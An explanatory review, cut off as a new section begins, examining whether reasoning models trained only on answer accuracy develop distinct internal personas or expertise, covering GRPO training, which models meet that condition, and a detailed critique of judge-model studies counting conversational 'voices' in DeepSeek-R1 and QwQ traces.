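# Whether reasoning models trained only for accuracy develop distinct internal personas or expertise

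## What accuracy-only training is, and what an "internal persona" could be

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. "Reasoning" is a technical label here, and Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, cautions against expecting these models to reason literally as humans do. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem repeatedly, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In accuracy-only training, the score depends on whether the final answer is right, and usually also on whether the response follows a set format, but not on how the model reasons.

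The resulting traces can read like a conversation in which one speaker proposes a method, another objects, and the disagreement is later settled. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, reported that these voices differ in personality and expertise, and that conversational text increases when training rewards only accuracy and format. To judge whether such training fills a model with characters or experts, we first need to establish which models had it and what "persona" or "expert" would mean for a neural network.

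### From base model to reasoning model

Accuracy-only training starts with a base model, which is a network already trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, in this way on 14.8 trillion tokens. The best-known reasoning models in this debate were built from it.

A base model only continues text, but it can already have learned ways of reasoning from its pretraining data. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), acknowledges that this data held so much mathematics and code that the base model had already been trained on many reasoning traces. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Any habit that appears after reinforcement learning may therefore have been present, at low frequency, before it began.

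Instruction tuning trains a base model to follow requests. Developers collect pairs of requests and good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model learns the style of the examples as well as their content. If the examples are chatty or argue with themselves, the model will tend to do the same, and imitation is enough to explain this without a theory of emergent personas.

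Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs questions whose answers a program can verify, but no example responses. As Raschka describes, the program can be a symbolic calculator for mathematics or a compiler with a set of tests for code. A correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0.

### One training step

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Kim and colleagues give the example of 25, 30, 3 and 4 with a target of 32, and the solution (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Suppose this puzzle comes up while a base model trains under the recipe that DeepSeek used for a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. (DeepSeek's own training data included a close relative, the 24 game.)

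The model first writes 16 separate traces for the puzzle, with enough randomness that they differ. In one, it might try sums mechanically and end with 30 + 25 − 3 × 4, which makes 43. Another might end with 25 + 3 + 4, which makes 32 but leaves the 30 unused, so a checker that requires all four numbers marks it wrong. In a third, the model might abandon a failed attempt, start again from 32 = 8 × 4, look for a way to make 8 from the other numbers, and reach the solution.

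A program then scores each trace, giving one point for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning and the answer inside the required markers. DeepSeek weighted the two equally. If all 16 traces follow the format and four solve the puzzle, those four receive 2 points and the other twelve receive 1.

Next the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each trace with the rest of its group. It computes an "advantage" for trace *i* from its reward *r*:

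A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful trace gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. The format point doesn't affect these advantages because every trace earned it. If all 16 traces had succeeded, or all 16 had failed in the same way, every advantage would be zero and the puzzle would provide no signal for favoring one trace over another.

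The last part of the step changes the network. Let ρ_i be the probability of trace *i* under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to increase the average, over the group, of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D

This quantity increases when ρ rises for a trace with a positive advantage or falls for a trace with a negative one. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so making a trace more likely means making its tokens more likely in that context. The clip removes the incentive to change ρ further once it has moved far enough, and the term β D penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point. Each step covered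 32 questions, with 512 traces in total. Over the full run of 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The trace is not scored, but the update covers both trace and answer, and GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage. Raschka's statement that the trace played no part in training or updating the model is therefore right only about the scoring. This means accuracy-only training could increase conversational text without anyone rewarding it directly. If traces in which one passage objects to another reach 32 more often, objections become more common. A verbal tic that happened to occur in the four successful traces would also be reinforced. Over many samples, a useless tic should gain nothing on average, but a habit that regularly accompanies something useful, such as trying more combinations, can become more common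 too. We would therefore expect conversational text to increase during training whether it helps or only accompanies something that does.

Kim and colleagues used a different algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in their own training runs and weighted accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1. PPO uses a second model to estimate, at each point in the trace, how much reward is still to come, so credit can vary from token to token. According to DeepSeek's report, PPO's usual penalty for drift also accumulates token by token and may discourage long responses. Two accuracy-only runs can therefore affect the shape of a trace somewhat differently.

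### Which models meet the condition

A model as a whole counts as accuracy-only only if, after pretraining, nobody taught it from examples how to reason and its reward depended solely on correct answers and format. DeepSeek-R1-Zero meets both conditions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained it directly from the base model. They deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The prompt still provided a little framing, since it described a conversation between a user and an assistant in which the assistant first thinks "in the mind" and then answers. This is less guidance than a set of worked examples would give, but it presents the reasoning trace as the private thoughts of one participant in a dialogue.

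Other groups have since adopted this "zero" setting, but the label covers only the first condition. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), for example, starts from base models with no supervised stage, yet its method replaces the model's answer with the reference answer instead of marking the model's answer right or wrong.

DeepSeek-R1, the far more widely used model, meets neither condition. DeepSeek built it because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, divides R1's training into four stages that alternate between imitation and reinforcement.

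The first stage is the most relevant to personas. DeepSeek sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote traces in a more natural, conversational style, then a language model rewrote more examples in the same style, and people checked the results. The company wanted the thinking in the first person because users find that more engaging. As a result, R1 more often writes "I", while R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek states that the vivid patterns in R1's reasoning "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

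DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for the share of words in the target language, so this stage already rewarded a property of the trace. Next, it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning traces that had led to correct answers, filtered for readability. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation, and DeepSeek asked for a conversational tone in the thinking for these. In the final stage, one reward model scored the helpfulness of the final summary alone, and another scored the harmlessness of the whole response, including the reasoning.

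Kim and colleagues describe R1 as derived from its base model through reinforcement learning, and infer that social reasoning emerges on its own, without explicit human supervision or fine-tuning. For R1, that inference cannot be right as stated, because people edited the model's first reasoning examples to sound conversational. The objection does not apply to their small training run on a base model.

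DeepSeek also released distilled models, which are smaller models that it fine-tuned on the same 800,000 examples. These models learned any voices in their traces by imitating R1's output, not directly from a reward for accuracy.

QwQ-32B, the other reasoning model in Kim and colleagues' comparisons, was not trained only for accuracy either. Its developer is Qwen, Alibaba's model team, whose model card, *QwQ-32B*, lists supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. Qwen's announcement says that training started from a "cold-start checkpoint", the usual name for a model already fine-tuned on some reasoning examples. Qwen then applied reinforcement learning to mathematics and code, using an accuracy checker and test cases. A further stage used a general reward model, which Alibaba Cloud (2025) credits with improving instruction-following and alignment with human preferences. Qwen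 did not describe the examples behind the checkpoint, so there is no way to tell how conversational they were.

This mixture is normal practice. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reasoning-focused reinforcement learning that also begins only after a cold-start phase. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, finds that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 both use imitation first, to establish the form, and then reinforcement.

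| Model | Training after pretraining | Accuracy-only? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning from the base model, for correct answers and format | Yes, apart from format |
| Qwen-2.5-3B in the baseline run by Kim and colleagues | The same, with accuracy weighted 0.9 and format 0.1 | Yes, apart from format |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Human-edited traces; reinforcement with a language reward; 800,000 more examples; reinforcement with reward models | No |
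| QwQ-32B | Supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement on mathematics and code; reinforcement with a general reward model | No |
| Qwen3 | Cold-start examples; reinforcement on checkable tasks; further mixed stages | No |
| Distilled R1 models | Imitation of the 800,000 examples | No |

Much of the evidence about voices and personas comes from the lower rows. Kim and colleagues counted voices in the traces of a later R1 release, R1-0528, and of QwQ-32B, and they looked inside a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. Such results can describe those models accurately, but they cannot establish that a reward for accuracy produced what was found.

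### Three claims that the word "persona" can hide

Someone who writes that a reasoning model contains a sceptic and an optimist may be talking about its text, its activity or its construction.

The text claim is that a trace contains several voices, meaning passages that a reader would assign to different perspectives. Supporting it requires readers who label traces independently and agree on how many voices there are, where they change and what each is like. The same readers should find fewer voices in text that plainly has one. This can all be done without examining the network's internals. A persona is a set of traits that recurs, so a cautious voice in one trace is evidence of a persona only if recognisably the same caution appears elsewhere.

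The activity claim is that the network's internal activity differs by role, with one pattern when it checks a step and another when it proposes one. In its weakest form, this is true of every language model, because producing different text requires different activity somewhere in the network. The claim becomes interesting if the pattern holds across topics and wordings and still separates checking from proposing when the vocabulary is matched. It would be even stronger if the pattern appeared before the words that reveal the role.

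The specialist claim is that the network contains separable parts, each of which does one kind of work. Evidence for it has to come from interventions showing that removing a part harms mainly the work that part does. Differences in activity are not enough, because one set of parameters can produce both a "checking" pattern and a "proposing" pattern, just as a loudspeaker moves differently for a violin and a drum without having a separate part for each.

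The text claim can hold without the other two (leaving aside the trivial form of the activity claim). A novelist working alone can write a quarrel between four people, and a base model that has read enough debates can continue a transcript of one. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) give experimental reasons to be cautious about inferring how a network works from its text in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on synthetic school mathematics in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. They also trained models on traces that belonged to different problems. These models still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, although none of the traces fitted the problem it accompanied.

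Short problems account for most of that 82%. At fifteen operations, accuracy fell to about 20%, not far above the 15% that a model would score by always answering zero. The models also learned by imitation rather than reinforcement, and Puduppully and colleagues note that a model may still reason usefully inside when its trace is invalid. Still, the experiments show that a model can copy the features of a trace from its training data while something else produces the answer. A passage that sounds like an organic chemist is therefore weak evidence that the model has an organic-chemistry component.

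A model that writes flat monologue could just as well have separable parts. DeepSeek-V3-Base has a "mixture-of-experts" design, which activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Engineers call a block of these parameters an "expert" whether or not it does a recognisable kind of work.

Each of the three claims also requires evidence that accuracy-only training *developed* the voices, the patterns or the specialists, which means finding more of them in the model after training than before.

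### The instruments

A judge model is a separate language model that labels or scores traces, used because there are too many for people to read. Kim and colleagues gave Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro written definitions of behaviours such as "conflict of perspectives" and had it count instances in each trace. They compared its counts with a human rater's using the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. The values for the four conversational behaviours ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. This agreement means the labels are reasonably repeatable, but it bears only on the text claim, because the judge's only input is text.

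A sparse autoencoder is a tool for breaking a network's activity into simpler pieces. At a given layer, the activity for one token is a list of a few thousand numbers, and individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning. The autoencoder, itself a small network, learns to rebuild that list as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a much larger set. Kim and colleagues applied an autoencoder with 32,768 features to the 15th layer of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. To interpret a feature, researchers collect passages in which it is active and have a language model summarise what the passages share. A label such as "expression of surprise" therefore summarises where the feature tends to be active, and it can miss much of what the feature does.

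Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes. While the model generates text, the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activity at each token:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

A positive strength amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. If adding the direction changes the text consistently, and adding other directions of comparable strength changes it much less, then the direction has a causal influence on the output. A judge model or an autoencoder alone cannot establish this. The result still does not establish the specialist claim, because adding a direction to a layer's activity disturbs everything downstream that reads from that layer, and the change in the text does not show which parts of the network produced it.

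## Studies of the text: counting voices and scoring their personality and expertise

The claim that reasoning traces contain several recognisable perspectives comes mainly from one observational study. Kim and colleagues gave six models the same 8,262 problems and ran a judge model on all 49,572 traces. The problems came from existing benchmarks and included simple true-or-false expressions, graduate-level science, hard competition mathematics and murder mysteries.

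Two of the six were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (the 0528 release) and QwQ-32B. Two more were instruction-tuned models built on the same bases, DeepSeek-V3 for R1 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct for QwQ. The last two were instruction-tuned Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, which helped to test the effect of size. All four instruction-tuned models scored low, so size alone does not make a trace more conversational. These four don't normally write long traces, so the prompts told them to reason step by step between a pair of markers before answering.

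Pairing the models this way keeps the base model roughly constant but does not isolate the effect of accuracy rewards, because R1 and QwQ also learned from examples of reasoning.

### Conversational behaviours and social roles

The judge counted four conversational behaviours in each trace. Question-answering is a question followed later by its answer, or "Let's try X" followed by a result. A conflict of perspectives is an expression of disagreement or correction, such as "Wait, that can't be right". Reconciliation is the combining of conflicting views. A perspective shift is any move to a different idea, assumption or approach. This is broader than a reasoning shift, where the model replaces one strategy with another. Studies of training runs have used a stricter detector for reasoning shifts.

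The judge also applied a scheme that the sociologist Robert Bales published in 1950 for coding discussions in small groups. Kim and colleagues combined its twelve roles into four categories: asking for information, opinions or suggestions; giving them; positive roles such as agreeing; and negative roles such as disagreeing or showing tension.

Reasoning models write much longer traces, and a longer text has more room for everything. To allow for this, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression for each behaviour:

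Y_ij = Σ_m β_m Model_m,ij + γ log(length_ij) + α + μ_i + ε_ij

Here Y_ij is 1 if trace *j* on problem *i* contains the behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. The term μ_i is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each problem. It accounts for whatever makes a problem harder or more argumentative for all six models, so the regression compares models on the same problem. The length term removes the part of the difference associated with longer text. Each β is a difference in probability. For question-answering, the β for R1 relative to V3 is 0.345, which means that on the same problem and at the same length, R1's trace is 34.5 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain at least two question-and-answer sequences.

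| Behaviour or role | R1 minus V3 (percentage points) | QwQ minus Qwen-2.5-32B (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 (not significant) | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |
| Asking | +18.9 | +20.0 |
| Giving | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Positive roles | +27.8 | +31.2 |
| Negative roles | +16.2 | +45.0 |

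Conflict of perspectives is the behaviour closest to the ordinary idea of a debate, and R1 and V3 do not differ significantly on it (95% CI −0.3 to 2.7 points, p = 0.127). Kim and colleagues report the other three behaviours for this pair in the main text, but this null result appears only in a supplementary table. After controlling for length, only one of the two reasoning models writes more disagreement than the model it is compared with.

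The differences in raw counts also depend heavily on trace length. R1 makes about four times as many information-giving statements per trace as V3 (58 against 14.6), but only 2.2 times as many question-and-answer sequences, 2.1 times as many conflicts, and 3.2 times as many perspective shifts and reconciliations. Relative to the amount of ordinary work in the trace, all four behaviours are therefore less frequent in R1 than in V3. This comparison is cruder than the regression, which measures whether a trace passes a threshold, and both results can hold. QwQ differs more clearly from its partner, with about five times as many information-giving statements but nearly seven times as many perspective shifts and about six times as many reconciliations.

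R1 asks far more often than V3, averaging 3.35 requests per trace compared with about 0.01, and the gap is much larger than trace length could explain. Readers who find R1's traces more conversational are noticing a real difference, much of which is in these questions.

The negative roles need careful interpretation because Bales's scheme counts expressing uncertainty as "shows tension", so "Hmm, I'm not sure about this" qualifies. Tension makes up about 60% of R1's negative roles and 76% of QwQ's. Antagonism (putting another person down) and solidarity (helping or praising another person) most clearly need a second person, and both are almost absent, averaging 0.00 in both models. Expressions of doubt, agreement and correction are common, but a person working alone also produces them.

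Some of the coded examples in the supplement show that the judge applied labels loosely. One task was to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." The judge marked several of R1's drafts, including "I hurled my hatred into the flames", as showing antagonism, apparently because the sentence is about hatred rather than because one speaker was hostile to another. This error hardly affects the averages, because antagonism is so rare. A more serious problem is that a failed arithmetic check can count as a conflict of perspectives. In a Countdown trace from the training experiment, one voice tries four sums and notes after each that the result is not 14. For that passage, the judge recorded four answered questions, four perspective shifts, four conflicts of perspectives and four verifications.

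### Difficulty and accuracy

If dialogue helps with reasoning, it should be more common where problems are harder. Kim and colleagues measured difficulty by having the judge rate each problem from 1 to 7 and by counting how many of the four instruction-tuned models got it wrong. The two measures agree moderately (rank correlation 0.53). On both, R1's traces show conversational behaviours more often for harder problems. The traces average 6.6 conflicts each on the hardest graduate-level science set and 0.5 on true-or-false expressions.

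The pattern has exceptions. The logical deduction problems have the lowest difficulty rating, 1.08, yet average 3.1 conflicts, while a set on logical fallacies, rated 4.15, averages 2.1. These averages also do not control for trace length, and harder problems generally produce longer traces. A single reasoner that makes more false starts on hard problems would produce the same trend.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy comes through these behaviours. They used mediation analysis, which divides a difference in outcome among the routes that may produce it. For each behaviour, one regression estimates how many more instances the reasoning models produce, and another estimates how accuracy changes with each instance. Multiplying the two estimates gives that behaviour's contribution. Reasoning models produce about 4.01 more question-and-answer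 sequences per trace, and each is associated with 0.009 higher accuracy, so these sequences contribute 4.01 × 0.009 = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points.

The routes through all eight conversational and social measures add up to 0.07. Another 0.01 goes through cognitive strategies that accompany them, such as verification. Kim and colleagues report that these social routes make up more than 20% of the sum of all routes.

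The published numbers are not fully consistent. The supplement's text gives a direct effect, the part that does not pass through any measured behaviour, of 0.06 and a total effect of 0.26, but the parts add up to only 0.14. The full table of estimates gives a direct effect of 0.253. With that value, the social routes make up 0.08 of about 0.33, or 24%, which matches the stated share, although the parts now exceed the stated total. The best reading is that the social routes account for about a fifth to a quarter of the total effect. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Kim and colleagues make a much stronger claim, describing the social behaviours as "together accounting for the accuracy advantage".

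The individual routes also do not look like a productive debate. Accuracy is 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional conflict or perspective shift. The total is positive mainly because of question-answering and the positive roles, which contribute about 0.08 by themselves. Most of the positive roles are agreement, such as "Yes, that makes sense". A trace that reaches the right answer contains more to agree with, so accuracy may produce the agreement rather than the reverse. The behaviours were not randomly assigned, so anything in training that improved both skill and style would also create a route in this analysis.

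### How the judge turned a trace into characters

Scoring personality and expertise, unlike counting questions and corrections, requires a decision about who is speaking. Kim and colleagues had the judge first decide how many perspectives the trace contained. For each perspective, it then completed the BFI-10, a ten-item questionnaire that psychologists use as a quick measure of the "Big Five" personality traits, and wrote a short description of the perspective's expertise. Finally, it divided the trace into turns and assigned each turn to a perspective.

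The questionnaire has two items for each trait. For agreeableness, they are "is generally trusting" and "tends to find fault with others". The judge answered each item as if it were the perspective, on a five-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". The trait score is the mean of the two answers, with the scale reversed for any item that describes the opposite of the trait. For example, a perspective that strongly agrees with "tends to find fault with others" gets 1 out of 5 on that item.

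In one of R1's traces, on a problem in organic chemistry, the judge found five perspectives:

| Perspective | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | What the judge described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner/Executor | 4 | 5 | 2 | Breaks the problem down and predicts each step |
| Associative Expert | 4 | 4 | 1 | Recalls similar reactions |
| Visualizer/Builder | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | Tries to construct and name molecules, with difficulty |
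| Critical Verifier | 1 | 5 | 2 | Re-examines assumptions and finds errors |
| Pragmatist/Strategist | 3 | 2 | 1 | Weighs the answer options and decides |

V3's trace on the same problem had a single perspective. It went through the reactions in numbered steps without correcting itself, called 8 "a reasonable estimate" and gave the wrong answer.

For each trait *j*, personality diversity is the standard deviation of the scores across the *N* voices in a trace:

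P_j = √[ (1/N) Σ_i (v_ij − v̄_j)² ]

Here v_ij is the score of voice *i* and v̄_j is the mean score for the trace. Suppose three voices score 2, 3 and 4 on neuroticism. The mean is 3, the squared deviations are 1, 0 and 1, their average is 0.67, and the square root is 0.82. The five chemistry voices score 2, 1, 5, 2 and 1, which gives 1.47. The 5 belongs to the Visualizer/Builder, which struggles to name molecules. Without that voice, the result would be 0.5.

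To measure diversity of expertise, Kim and colleagues used an embedding model, which converts each written description into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. If e_i is the embedding for voice *i* and ē is the average of the embeddings in the trace, then

E = √[ (1/N) Σ_i (1 − cos(e_i, ē)) ]

The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. If two voices have embeddings of equal length at right angles, meaning that their descriptions have nothing in common, the average lies at 45 degrees to each. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71, so each voice's distance from the average is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, and the square root of 0.29 is 0.54.

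Kim and colleagues describe this measure as the mean cosine distance, which would be 0.29 in the example, but their formula takes the square root of that mean. The square root does not change which traces rank as more diverse, but it enlarges small distances. For instance, a mean distance of 0.04 becomes a score of 0.20.

The judge found more voices in the reasoning models' traces, and the voices differed more on most measures. These are the differences after controlling for the number of perspectives:

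| Diversity in | R1 minus V3 | QwQ minus Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | +0.567 | +0.825 |
| Agreeableness | +0.297 | +0.490 |
| Openness | +0.110 | +0.268 |
| Extraversion | +0.103 | +0.253 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.291 | −0.402 |
| Expertise | +0.179 | +0.250 |

The personality formula gives a standard deviation in points on the five-point scale. If a trace has two voices, the standard deviation is half the gap between their scores, so an increase of 0.567 means the judge scored them about 1.1 points further apart, which is a substantial difference.

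Any trace with one voice scores exactly zero on every measure of difference between voices. Adding a second voice replaces that zero with whatever gap the judge reports, while adding a fifth may change the score little. If the control for the number of perspectives was linear, the estimates of how different the voices are would still partly reflect how many there are. Comparing only traces with two or more voices would avoid this problem.

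By contrast, the reasoning models' voices differ less in conscientiousness. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the voices are consistently engaged and dutiful. They note that in research on human teams, variation in extraversion and neuroticism tends to help performance, while variation in conscientiousness tends to hurt it. A simpler explanation is that the conscientiousness items concern laziness and doing a thorough job, and nearly every passage of a long, careful trace looks thorough. The match with human teams would be more convincing if the judge had scored the voices on something other than the work they were doing.

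### Tests of the judge on human debates

These scores would be meaningless if the judge invented speakers, so Kim and colleagues tested it on text with known speakers. They took 1,196 conversations from the Intelligence Squared debates, removed the speaker labels and joined each conversation into a single block of text.

The judge's estimates had a rank correlation with the true values of 0.86 for the number of speakers and 0.89 for the number of turns. To test whether it assigned words to the right people, Kim and colleagues matched its perspectives to the real speakers in the way that gave the most agreement. It assigned 82% of the words correctly with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. The accuracy is 73% when weighted by the number of perspectives the judge found in the models' traces. The judge can clearly separate real speakers, although it assigns about a quarter of the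 words to the wrong one.

Expertise was harder to infer. The diversity that the judge inferred had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the diversity of the participants' real biographies, so the two rankings share about 30% of their variation (0.55² ≈ 0.30). This is enough to compare large groups of traces but not to trust the profile of any single voice.

The personality scores had no such test. Kim and colleagues do not compare them with any real person's answers to the questionnaire, so the largest differences in the table above are the least validated.

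A more basic gap is that every debate in the test had between two and eight participants. The test therefore doesn't show whether the judge would report one voice when there is only one, which is what matters for a reasoning trace. A rank correlation reflects only order, so a judge that always counted one speaker too many would still score a perfect 1. The natural test is a transcript of a person thinking aloud while solving a problem, with hesitations and corrections, but neither the article nor its supplement includes one.

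This omission matters because of the judge's instructions. Kim and colleagues defined a perspective as a distinct "cognitive perspective or reasoning role". They listed signs of a new perspective, including words such as "wait", "actually" and "let me check", error correction, and moves between calculation and verification or between subproblems. They told the judge to treat each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives. A single student who writes "Now for part b. Wait, I dropped a minus sign" would show several of these signs.

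The instruction-tuned models provide a partial check. The judge found only one voice in each of the two V3 traces in the supplement, so it evidently does not split every text into several voices. But those traces are easy cases, because they contain few of the listed words and hardly any corrections. A human think-aloud transcript, or a trace in which one character openly doubts and corrects himself, would be a much harder test.

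The judge's two tasks, counting the voices and rating them, also depend on each other. The judge did both in a single response, and the list of signs that separate one perspective from another includes "personality traits" and "domain knowledge". The judge could therefore place a boundary because two passages seemed to differ in personality, then report that the resulting voices had different personalities. Having one judge divide the traces and another rate the pieces without seeing where they came from would remove this circularity.

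### Whether a personality score adds anything to the role

In the chemistry example, the Critical Verifier scores 1.0 on agreeableness, the lowest possible value. The score is the mean of two items, so the judge must have strongly disagreed that this voice is trusting and strongly agreed that it finds fault with others. But a verifier's job is to find fault, and the judge wrote that this one "skeptically re-evaluates prior assumptions". In this case, the low agreeableness score adds nothing to the fact that the passages contain objections.

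The same applies to neuroticism, whose items concern nervousness and the ability to handle stress. The Visualizer/Builder scores the maximum of 5, and its passages are the ones in which the model struggles to name a molecule and keeps starting again. These expressions of uncertainty also count as tension in Bales's scheme. Neuroticism and agreeableness show the largest increases in diversity, and they also overlap most with doubt and disagreement, which the judge had already counted under other names. The findings about conflict, negative roles and personality should therefore not count as independent support for one another.

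People's traits show in how they work, and a disagreeable person may well become a good checker. But a persona also has to recur. The voice that objects in chemistry would have to stay blunt when it proposes an idea, and a similar voice would have to appear in other traces. Kim and colleagues scored each trace separately and report no attempt to match voices between traces. Their results show that passages within a trace differ in tone and function, but not that the model has a stable set of personas.

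The expertise score can also count differences in function as differences in expertise. Kim and colleagues asked the judge to describe both "domain expertise and cognitive function", and in the chemistry trace it mostly described functions. The planner, the verifier and the builder all use the same organic chemistry, but the score treats their expertise as diverse because descriptions of planning and checking lie apart in the embedding space. When the judge names different fields in one trace, such as physics and finance, the score is a better measure of diversity of expertise. The published averages do not separate these cases.

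The examples also contain an apparent slip. The supplement describes the single voice in V3's chemistry trace as an expert in creative writing, in the same words it uses for the voice in V3's sentence-rewriting trace. This is probably a copying error in the table rather than a mistake by the judge, but it makes one of the few published profiles unusable.

Kim and colleagues also compared the text scores with activity inside a network. R1's traces activated a wider range of features that another model had labelled as related to personality or expertise. The network was processing the same text, so this result is more a further description of that text than an independent check on the scores.

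### The same kind of text as the work of one reasoner

Researchers in mathematics education have long studied the material missing from the judge's validation. In the 1980s Alan Schoenfeld developed a theory of problem-solving from hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar mathematics. He divided each session into episodes of reading, analyzing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. When a student moves from implementing to verifying, the activity changes but the speaker is still the same person.

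*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) applied this scheme to traces from one model on one dataset. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) extended it to a diverse set of models and labeled every sentence automatically, to compare how often each kind of episode occurs and which kinds tend to follow which. The labels cover planning, exploring and checking, and applying them doesn't require deciding how many speakers a trace contains.

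Schoenfeld's theory also separates what a solver knows from how the solver uses that knowledge, whereas the expertise score of Kim and colleagues combines the two. In his terms, the five chemistry voices look like one body of knowledge used in different episodes. The Planner/Executor roughly corresponds to planning and implementing, the Associative Expert to analysis, the Visualizer/Builder to exploration and the Critical Verifier to verification. Only the Pragmatist/Strategist, which chooses between the answer options, has no obvious counterpart among the original six episodes.

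Episode coding can also account for trace length more directly. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) trained a classifier to sort sentences into eight episode categories, using labelled sentences from the traces of 15 models (102,000 for training and 18,000 for testing). The classifier gives the fraction of each trace that belongs to each category, which does not rise merely because the trace is longer. The paper compared traces before and after training that makes models stop reasoning sooner. The traces became shorter, but the shares of implementing, exploring and verifying hardly changed, whereas a raw count of verifications would have fallen. Counts of conflicts and questions can likewise differ between models simply because one writes more than another.

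Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, described R1's traces as a series of cycles. They read traces by hand to identify recurring stages, then had GPT-4o label 400 traces, 100 from each of four kinds of task, and inspected the labels. The model begins by defining the problem. In the "bloom" cycle, usually the longest, it breaks the problem into parts and reaches an interim answer. It then reconsiders its work in "reconstruction" cycles before reaching a final decision. The time spent on defining the problem and on the final decision was similar across tasks, and most of the variation came from the reconstruction cycles.

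One of their examples asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. R1's trace reaches the correct answer, 3, almost immediately. It then returns three times to the question of whether "half that much" could mean something else, and arrives at 3 each time. These passages open with "Wait", "But, hold on" and "Alternatively", and the judge in the other study was told to treat such words as signs of a new perspective. The passages can also be read as one person returning to the same doubt.

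Marjanović and colleagues call this repetition rumination. They measured it in mathematics problems by the share of five-word sequences that recur in a trace, and by the variety of its vocabulary:

H = − Σ_w p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

Here p(w) is the fraction of the trace's N words that are the word *w*. The measure is high when the words are varied and low when a few dominate. Traces became more repetitive and less varied as problems became harder.

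Together, the two studies' results suggest that some of the extra conflict on hard problems is repetition. The judge counted each occurrence of a conflict, so ten returns to one objection count as much as ten different objections. Debate is useful because it brings in considerations that a single speaker would miss, which rumination doesn't do. However, longer traces naturally repeat more phrases, so part of the trend may again come from length, and the two studies may have used different releases of R1.

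Some reconstruction cycles introduce something new. In another example, R1 has to count the ways to seat eight people around a table with three of them together. It soon reaches the correct answer, 720, but then fixes one person's position and gets 240. It keeps comparing the two methods, and by the twentieth cycle it has also produced 480. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that such cycles work like self-consistency sampling, in which a model solves the same problem several times and the most common answer is chosen, except that R1 makes its attempts one after another in a single trace. This would explain how disagreement in the text could improve accuracy without any difference in personality or expertise, since the attempts only need to differ in their methods or mistakes.

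A model can evidently learn to reason at length without adopting R1's style. In a smaller comparison, Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasons much as R1 does, while gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, reasons very differently.

The same passage can correctly be described as a sceptic speaking or as a verification episode, and the first description may be a convenient summary for a reader. The two descriptions would make different predictions only if the supposed speakers had properties that could not be predicted from their current activity. One could test this by taking passages from the same episode category, hiding the surrounding text and asking whether a judge can still sort them by voice, or by checking whether a voice from one trace is recognisable in another. Until someone runs such a test, the episode description explains the published scores with fewer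 assumptions, because it needs only one reasoner who changes activity.

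## Training runs rewarded only for correct answers

To find out whether a reward for correct answers produces voices in a model's reasoning, researchers have to train the model under a known reward and examine its traces at intervals, because traces from a finished model can't show when or why its reasoning took on its features.

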